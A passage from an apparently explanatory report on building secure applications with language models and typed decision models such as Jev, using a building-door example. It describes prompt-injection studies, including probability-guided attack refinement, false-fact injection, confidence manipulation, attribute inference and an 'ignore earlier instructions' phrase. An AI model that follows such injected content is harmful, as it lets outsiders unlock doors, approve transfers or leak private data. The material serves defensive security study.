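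The rise in the attack success rate from under 0.5% to between 10% and 25% can't be attributed entirely to stronger attacks, because the two studies also used different base models and different definitions of success. Piet and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output was exactly "HACKED", whereas in the re-test a summary that ended in "pwned" counted.

Suri and McCrae conclude that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack, but the evidence is thin. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so a high similarity score for a model of the same family is unsurprising. The remaining evidence comes from three Jatmo models, of which the best summariser was also the most vulnerable. The result is still a reason for developers to repeat security tests after improving a model's quality.

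### Specialised and general computer-use agents

Some developers specialise a model by training it further for a job, without trying to remove its other abilities. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 agents that operate phones and computers by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Thirteen were specialised for this work, and the other nine were general models that had also received some training for it.

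The safety test covered distracting pop-ups, ordinary faults such as a lost network connection, and misleading content planted by an adversary. The researchers classed each action as correct, unsafe or neither, and ranked agents by the percentage of correct actions minus the percentage of unsafe ones. Five of the seven lowest-ranked agents were general models, and GLM-4.5V was the only general model in the top six. Specialised agents also took the top eight places in an overall ranking that included task performance, speed and cost.

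Size doesn't explain the gap, since the general models were larger on average. The results are more mixed among agents of similar size. The table's group averages exclude GLM-4.5V, and some groups contain only one agent.

| Parameters | Safety score, specialised | Safety score, general | Unsafe actions, specialised | Unsafe actions, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 billion | 55.5 | 48.1 | 7.5% | 10.1% |
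| 4 billion | 68.4 | 54.4 | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| 7–8 billion | 62.0 | 54.7 | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| 32 billion | 64.3 | 64.6 | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| 72 billion | 66.9 | 63.2 | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The specialised agents did better than the general models at the smaller sizes, but the two groups were level at 32 billion parameters. Capability may explain part of the difference, because the score depends on finding the correct action as well as avoiding the unsafe one. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the smaller general models also took more unsafe actions. Skill at the job didn't guarantee safety either, as AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed the most tasks but came 15th for safety.

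Differences in training are harder to rule out as an explanation. The agents came from different developers, who used different data and methods. Two specialised agents of similar size, UI-Venus-1.5-8B and OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, scored 73.4 (the highest of all the agents) and 50.0, a larger difference than that between the two groups. To isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers would need to train copies of one model for narrow and broad work with equal care.

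Wu and colleagues suggest that general models understand language better and so are more likely to notice and follow a malicious instruction. But they also found that all six agents with at least 32 billion parameters ranked in the top ten for safety, which they attribute to larger models being better at telling useful information from unsafe information. Better understanding may first expose a model to hidden instructions and then help it reject them, but the study doesn't test this.

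On average, planted content caused specialised agents to act unsafely 6.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for general agents. Both groups handled ordinary faults equally poorly, with about 41% of actions correct. Specialised training may therefore have helped agents resist manipulation without helping them cope with ordinary faults.

### The case for precisely specified modules

Software engineers have long preferred to build large systems from modules, parts that each have a defined job. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only that, specialists have been able to study it for decades, and nearly all complex modern software relies on it.

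When a module's task is clearly defined, engineers can test the module on its own and replace it without rebuilding the rest of the system. They can also work out the fewest privileges it needs and grant only those, which limits the damage if it fails. For some programs, they can prove before release that the code meets its specification.

However, a narrow task may still be poorly specified. A Jatmo model may only summarise emails, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary correct. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a formal specification as a program that checks whether another program works correctly. They report a conjecture that, for many tasks, this checker would need more than a million lines of code. People may also disagree about the right answer, as residents might about whether to let food couriers up to the flats.

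In such cases, the paper recommends specifying who decides and how. One project it cites gave donors, recipients, volunteers and a charity a say in how software allocated donated food. The building's residents could similarly agree on a procedure for changing the courier rule, and the developer could then program the rule they chose.

### What learning across tasks adds

The strongest argument against narrow models is that learning several tasks together can make a model more accurate. Stein's paradox, described earlier, shows that estimating even unrelated quantities together can improve accuracy.

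Suppose four quantities have true values of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and each measurement has a random error with a variance of 1. Using every measurement as it stands gives an expected squared error of 1 for each quantity, or 4 in total. Now multiply every measurement by 0.8. For a true value θ, the expected squared error becomes

0.8² + 0.2²θ².

That is 0.64 for each of the zeros and 1.28 for the 4, so the total falls to 3.2. Stein's method uses all the measurements to choose a multiplier that lowers the expected total whatever the true values are. But in this example the estimate of the fourth quantity is less accurate than before, and the same could happen to the door role if it is the unusual one among the building's tasks. This arithmetic doesn't describe how language models learn, so the developer has to test the door role to find out.

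Even a model with one job has to understand ordinary language, which it learns from text on many subjects. Jatmo relies on this general training in both its base model and its teacher model. The base model's training made 400 examples enough to produce a useful summariser, but it also left the traces of instruction-following that were exploited in the re-test. A classifier trained only on door requests would have no such traces, but it would need many more examples and would probably understand unusual wording less well.

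### Maintaining several narrow models

Narrow models are also harder to adapt. If the manager changes the format of the email digest, a developer using a general-purpose model can edit a sentence in the prompt. With Jatmo, the developer has to generate new examples, retrain the model and test it. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (Garg, 2025) describes a similar choice between changing what a model receives and changing the model itself. Garg, who works at a security company, writes from experience in a field where knowledge can go out of date in months. A block of flats changes more slowly, except for its list of expected visitors, which the application can keep in a database instead of training the model on it.

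Separate models can save some testing, though. Suppose each of the three roles needs two rounds of fine-tuning a year. If they share a model, each of the six updates could affect every role, so the developer has to run 6 × 3 = 18 sets of tests. With a separate model for each role, each update affects only one role, so six sets are enough. But the developer then has to host and secure three models.

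### Cases that nobody trained for

A tool adapted too closely to one setting may fail outside it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues borrow a term for this from biology, "hypertelia", which describes a body part that has grown so much that it hinders the animal, such as the teeth of a sabre-toothed tiger. A classifier trained on residents and delivery drivers will still produce an answer when someone reports water pouring through a ceiling, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible one.

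If a visitor has no valid code, the application could pass them to a general-purpose model that has no unlock command. That model could ask about the leak, in Portuguese if necessary, and send a summary to the manager, who would check the visitor's story before opening the door.

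## Restricting the output to a typed decision

A developer can also restrict what a model can output without changing its training. A typed decision model returns a choice, a score or a probability, and ordinary code acts on the answer. TypeSafe AI released the first public one, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the company's founder describes it as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out".

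Other suppliers followed within days. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 such models or model families released by 20 November, including ones from Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Part of their appeal is their low price. At launch, Jev cost $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*).

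A model with restricted output can still do more than one job. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) calls Jev a "general-purpose decision oracle" and cites studies that used it to find the causes of crashes in police reports, check statements against contracts and spot errors in radiology reports. The building's developer could use Jev to sort maintenance emails, route tenants' questions and judge door requests. All three roles would share one set of weights and therefore the same faults.

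### How an application asks for a decision

The application sends Jev a "state", which is the text or data to judge, along with one or more questions. Questions come in three main types.

| Type | What Jev returns | Example at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | One of up to 255 options, with a probability for each | Is this a delivery, a booked visit, an emergency or something else? |
| Score | A position on a scale that the developer describes | How urgent is the request, from 0 to 2? |
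| Noul (from "Bernoulli") | The probability that a statement is true | The visitor says that someone is hurt |

Jev evaluates each question separately, so its answer about urgency doesn't affect its answer about the purpose of the visit.

TypeSafe trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities, but it hasn't published the details. Wang and colleagues describe an independent imitation called Eve-RLCD. During training, that model samples an answer and receives the reward

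r = c − p,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "booked visit" a probability of 90% on a kind of request where that answer is right 70% of the time. The average reward for the answer is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so training lowers its probability. At 50%, the average reward would be +0.2 and training would raise the probability. The two pressures balance at 70%.

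### Two ways to ask about the door

The obvious question for the door role is "Should the door open?", and the application could unlock the door whenever Jev answers yes with a probability above 90%. Wang and colleagues give a similar example from banking. A customer asks to send $25,000 to a new recipient, Jev gives a 97% probability that the bank should approve the transfer, and the application sends the money. Anyone who can change Jev's answer can therefore get the door unlocked or the transfer approved.

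Asking the model a narrower question avoids this. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company, describes a customer-support example in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund. Program code then checks whether the customer is eligible and limits the amount.

A visitor at the door might say, "I'm here about the lift, and my code is 4172." The application sends those words to Jev to classify the purpose of the visit. Jev returns "booked visit" with a probability of 94%. The deterministic check described earlier then determines whether the door opens, so a burglar whom Jev misclassifies as an engineer still needs a valid code.

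The model is more useful for visitors without a code, because the program can use its answer to call the right person. A keypad could handle visitors with codes just as well as the model.

### What the format prevents and what it leaves open

A typed answer can't carry an attacker's sentence to another part of the application, and it can't include a neighbour's phone number. If a maintenance email contains a hidden instruction, the next component receives only a label such as "urgent". This gives much the same protection as the fixed fields that Jacob and colleagues used to separate privileges.

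Almeida says that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". Jev can't invent a sentence, but it can give a 95% probability to the wrong option, and that mistake can open a door. The output format also doesn't show whether the state given to Jev is true. If a forged email has put the false K. Marsh on the visitor list, Jev receives the same evidence as it would for a real engineer.

Typed answers can also leak information. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but eight such answers can distinguish 2^8 = 256 possibilities, which is enough to identify one of the building's 200 tenants.

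Wang and colleagues tested this with a customer-service application whose state included private details. They worded requests so that one of these details would determine which team received them, then swapped the teams to confirm that the detail had determined the choice. They correctly inferred gender, age group, ethnicity and whether the person had heart disease in all 200 test cases for each attribute. They used only Jev's choices, so hiding the probabilities would not have stopped them.

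The application didn't need those details to choose a team, so its developer could have left them out. The door program can likewise leave the list of residents who are away out of its requests and look up one resident after Jev has answered. If every request includes the list, a stranger might learn who is on it by noticing whether the intercom calls a flat or the manager.

### When to call the manager

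TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* recommends "confidence-gated routing", in which the application acts on confident answers and refers the others to a person. For Choice and Score questions, Jev returns a separate confidence value. This value measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether the answer is correct, so it can be high even when the model has been thoroughly misled.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that a visitor is entitled to enter, L the cost of admitting someone who isn't, and m the cost of calling the manager. Opening the door costs less on average than calling when (1 − p)L < m, which means

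p > 1 − m/L.

If admitting a stranger is 1,000 times as bad as phoning the manager, the threshold is 99.9%. Jev's probabilities may not be precise enough to apply that threshold. The probabilities recorded in *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) came in steps of 0.01. If the service rounds to the nearest step, a reported probability of 1.00 could mean anything from 99.5% upwards. Referral by confidence works better for less serious mistakes, such as ringing the wrong flat about a parcel. If that mistake is ten times as bad as phoning the manager, the threshold is only 90%.

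Developers also need to choose thresholds using their own data. When Wang and colleagues used Jev to detect AI-written text, replacing the default 50% threshold with one chosen on separate examples raised its average accuracy from 78% to 89%.

A threshold that works on ordinary requests can still fail under attack. *Nudge the Judge* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a share-trading program that ignored Jev's reading of the news if its confidence was below 0.5. Misleading web content lowered Jev's confidence in a negative report from 0.70 to 0.16. Jev still labelled the report negative, but the program discarded the warning. At the door, low confidence should lead to a phone call, so an attacker gains less by lowering it.

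Too many calls would overload the manager. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends referring only high-risk actions to a reviewer, giving the reviewer enough context, and having a backup if the first reviewer doesn't respond. The building's manager should therefore see the visitor's words and the result of the code check, because "62% confident" alone provides very little information.

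### How easily attackers can steer Jev

Published success rates for attacks on Jev range from 0% to 100%, depending largely on what the attacker controls and what counts as success.

Wu and Lim adapted 510 cases from a set of tests for AI agents. In each case, Jev received a user's task and the output of a tool, such as an email reader, with an attacker's instruction inside. It chose among three actions, including the attacker's. Jev never returned an action outside the list, and it chose the attacker's action in nine cases (1.8%). Adding a phrase that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions reduced that number to zero.

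A program then revised each attack 24 times, guided by the probabilities Jev returned. Successful attacks rose to 18 (3.5%), counting only those that worked in at least three of five fresh attempts. Jev chose the attacker's action with a confidence of 0.7 or more in 0.2% of attempts, all in the same case.

In 13 cases, Jev favored the safe action only slightly, or already favored the attacker's, before the revisions began, and all 13 attacks succeeded. Of 468 other attacks, where Jev clearly favored the safe action and the attacker's text was a small part of a longer document, only one succeeded. Wu and Lim found this pattern after the experiment, so it needs to be confirmed on new cases. If it holds, a visitor at an intercom is well placed to attack Jev, because the visitor supplies most of its input.

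Wang and colleagues gave attackers a similar advantage, and Jev did much worse. It had to route support requests, decide whether a customer was asking to cancel a subscription, and rate the severity of a fault. It made no mistakes on 200 ordinary cases of each task, but the results depended heavily on the wording when hostile text was added. One technique steered 93.5% of routing decisions and no cancellation decisions, while another steered every cancellation decision and 1.7% of severity ratings.

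The most reliable techniques succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three tasks. One of them disputed the information already in the state and supplied false facts. Some of its successes are debatable, because if a message adds that the customer now wants to cancel, "yes" is a reasonable answer to whether the customer is asking to cancel. But the application would still act on a false claim, and Jev has no independent way to check it.

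Luo and colleagues examined 356 popular software projects that use Jev and found 228 in which outside text could reach one of its decisions. They then tailored attacks to each application and revised them based on the results. In 81.5% of 2,273 tests, the attack changed the decision that the program acted on.

That figure is much higher than Wu and Lim's partly because any change in the decision counted as a success, whereas Wu and Lim required one particular harmful action. The attacks were also written for each application rather than borrowed from tests of other systems. Both studies used Jev 1.13.0, so the gap isn't due to a version difference. Neither figure predicts how often a stranger would get past the building's door.

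Luo and colleagues, with help from a language model, classed 98.6% of the changed decisions in their tests as potentially unsafe. Of those, 92.5% had an indirect effect, with misleading information passing into later steps. Only five cases involved access control, all in one application.

Attacks on ten applications changed 79.8% of Jev's decisions on average. When the same attacks were replayed with other models in Jev's place, they changed 60.7% of decisions on average for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacks had been developed against Jev, so this difference doesn't show that Jev is easier to manipulate. Attacks developed against GPT-5.6 Sol might have produced the opposite result.

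The seven existing defences tested helped little. The best one marked where the untrusted text began and ended, which lowered the share of changed decisions from 78.7% to 68.9%.

### What security training adds

Training can make a typed decision model much more accurate on security tasks. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models built like Jev on 118,818 questions covering 14 tasks, including detecting prompt injection, recognising attacks in network traffic and applying rules about failed logins. Accuracy improved on every task at every model size. The table shows the average accuracy across tasks.

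| Parameters | Before security training | After security training | Text-generating model with the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 50.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 2 billion | 52.2% | 93.0% | Not tested |
| 4 billion | 67.9% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 9 billion | 69.8% | 94.1% | Not tested |

The last column shows that the gains came from the training, not the typed format. Text-generating models that were trained on the same data and output only the label of their answer scored almost the same as the typed models. The typed models used 19% to 27% less graphics memory, which lowers cost but doesn't make them more secure.

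The starting scores were also low. The two smallest models began below 62.9%, the score they would have got by always giving the most common answer.

Six of the tasks required the model to apply a rule stated in its input, such as whether the number of failed logins had reached a limit. On these, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 84.6% to 99.9%. But the researchers used a program to compute the correct answers, so a developer could use a similar program instead of the model and get them all right. A program could also apply the door's rules about codes and hours.

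The trained models are more useful for judgements that are hard to program, although they raise false alarms. In a test on a different collection of prompt injections, with four worked examples in the input, the 4-billion-parameter model detected 99.8% of the injections but also flagged 32.6% of the harmless texts. At that rate, if the building received 30 harmless maintenance emails a day, the manager would have to review about ten of them. Chen and colleagues note that attack prevention in a working system needs to be tested separately.

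### Faults in the code around the model

An application can do the wrong thing even when the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues found an example in HA-Jev, a program that lets people control their homes by typing requests. When a user asked it to lock the front door, the program gave the model, Jev, a list of actions. The description of "turn_off" included the words "or lock it", so Jev correctly chose "turn_off". But for locks, the program's code translated "turn off" as "unlock", so it produced a command to unlock the door.

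This was one of 1,359 vulnerabilities in the study. Li and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that used any of the 27 models or families between 15 September and 26 November 2026. They collected security advisories and reports from those projects, and kept a report if it gave evidence of a specific weakness in released or merged code connected with the decision model. After removing duplicates, they sorted the vulnerabilities, which came from 523 projects, into 17 types. The table shows seven of these types, with invented equivalents for the building.

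| Type of fault | Cases | What it could mean for the building |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out sensitive data unintentionally | 202 | The whole residents' file goes to the model's supplier |
| Exposing private data the application holds | 174 | A log shows who is away |
| Incomplete policy enforcement | 172 | One route to the unlock command skips the visitor list |
| Weak checks on who is using a service | 152 | Anyone on the building's wi-fi can send commands to the lock |
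| Poor limits on resource use | 147 | A flood of requests uses up the month's budget |
| Allowing an action after a decision fails | 78 | The door opens if Jev doesn't answer |
| Trusting outside content as instructions or evidence | 35 | A visitor's claim counts as a note from the manager |

The most common faults were less serious than some rarer ones. The two types that expose data made up 376 cases, but only seven of those had a high impact. Incomplete policy enforcement had a high impact in 44 of 172 cases.

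Li and colleagues also traced the 1,359 vulnerabilities to 34 root causes. They found that 781 of the vulnerabilities arose before the application used the model's answer, in steps such as choosing what to send to the model and checking what came back. Another 373 arose when the application carried out a decision or reused an old one.

In one project, the model's supplier rejected a request because of a login problem, so the model made no decision. The program displayed a warning, but the same code also returned "allow", which would have let an AI agent delete a research draft without asking the user. Another project approved any command that began with a permitted word, without calling the model or checking whether the rest of the command could overwrite the file that controls who may log in.

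Developers began work on 1,089 of the vulnerabilities, with these results:

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The fix blocked the reported attack | 755 |
| The fix worked only if the user configured the application correctly | 136 |
| The attack still worked after the fix | 198 |
| Nobody began a fix | 270 |

The last two rows add up to 468 vulnerabilities (34.4%) without an effective fix. Some of the reports were only weeks old, so that share may since have fallen. But some developers knowingly left a weakness in place. One found that a program accepted a claim because of high confidence that it was *unsupported*, but postponed the fix because a stricter check might block legitimate work and nobody had yet measured how often that would happen.

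### Why the fault count can't show which design is safer

The study has no comparison group of applications that use free-text models, so it can't show whether typed decisions make applications safer. Many of the faults, such as leaked passwords and unprotected services, also occur in software with no AI.

Comparing the number of reported faults wouldn't show which design is safer either, because that number also depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose the typed applications contain 100 faults and reviewers find 80% of them, while the free-text applications contain 300 and reviewers find 20%. The typed applications would have 80 reported faults and the free-text applications 60, so the typed ones would look less safe even though they contain fewer faults.

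The study doesn't show how common faults are among typed applications either. It gives 523 as both the number of applications identified and the number with vulnerabilities, so readers can't tell how many had none.

The 35 cases of misplaced trust in outside content are also weak evidence that prompt injection is rare. Luo and colleagues changed at least 80% of the tested decisions in 202 of their 228 applications. People may report a leaked password more often than a decision that someone could manipulate.

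For a fair comparison, developers would need to build the same applications both ways, with the same permissions and checks, and reviewers would need to spend equal effort attacking each version.

### Writing the door program

The faults that Li and colleagues found suggest how the building's program should handle an answer from Jev. A simple version might be:

```
answer = ask_jev(visitor_words, purpose_question)

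if answer is missing, late or invalid:
    keep_locked(door)
    call_manager()
elif answer.choice == "booked visit" and booking_is_valid(code, door, now):
    unlock(door)
else:
    keep_locked(door)
    call_manager()
```

The program should check that the answer is one of the options it offered, that the probabilities add up to 1 (allowing for rounding) and that the answer belongs to the current request. These checks can detect a damaged or misplaced answer, but not a wrong one. Incomplete checks on data passing to or from the model caused 104 of the vulnerabilities.

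**The program should block the action when the decision fails.** An error, a timeout or an unknown setting should never lead to the unlock command. The program should instead call the manager by a route that works without Jev.

The application should enforce permissions in code. The function that sends the unlock command should check the booking itself, so that no other part of the application can skip the check. It should also enforce each code's limits on door, time and reuse. Without these limits, an approval for the street door at 2 p.m. might open the boiler room an hour later. Poor control over reused approvals caused 49 of the vulnerabilities.

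The typed format makes this code much easier to test. If Jev can return one of five purposes or fail to answer, there are six possible results. Combining these with a valid or invalid code, 20 doors and 24 hours gives 6 × 2 × 20 × 24 = 5,760 cases. A developer can run all of them in seconds by replacing Jev with a dummy that returns each result. The door should stay locked whenever the code is invalid, even if the dummy returns "booked visit" with complete certainty. A similar test that checked HA-Jev's final command for every choice would have revealed the reversed lock.

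Tests with a dummy don't cover the wording of the questions. If a developer changes "Is this visitor expected?" to "Is there a reason to refuse this visitor?", Jev still returns a number between 0 and 1, but 0.95 now means the opposite. Option names can also affect the answer. Li and colleagues cite research in which Jev followed an option's name even when the name conflicted with the option's definition. After any change in wording, the developer should run real requests through both Jev and the program and check what the lock does.
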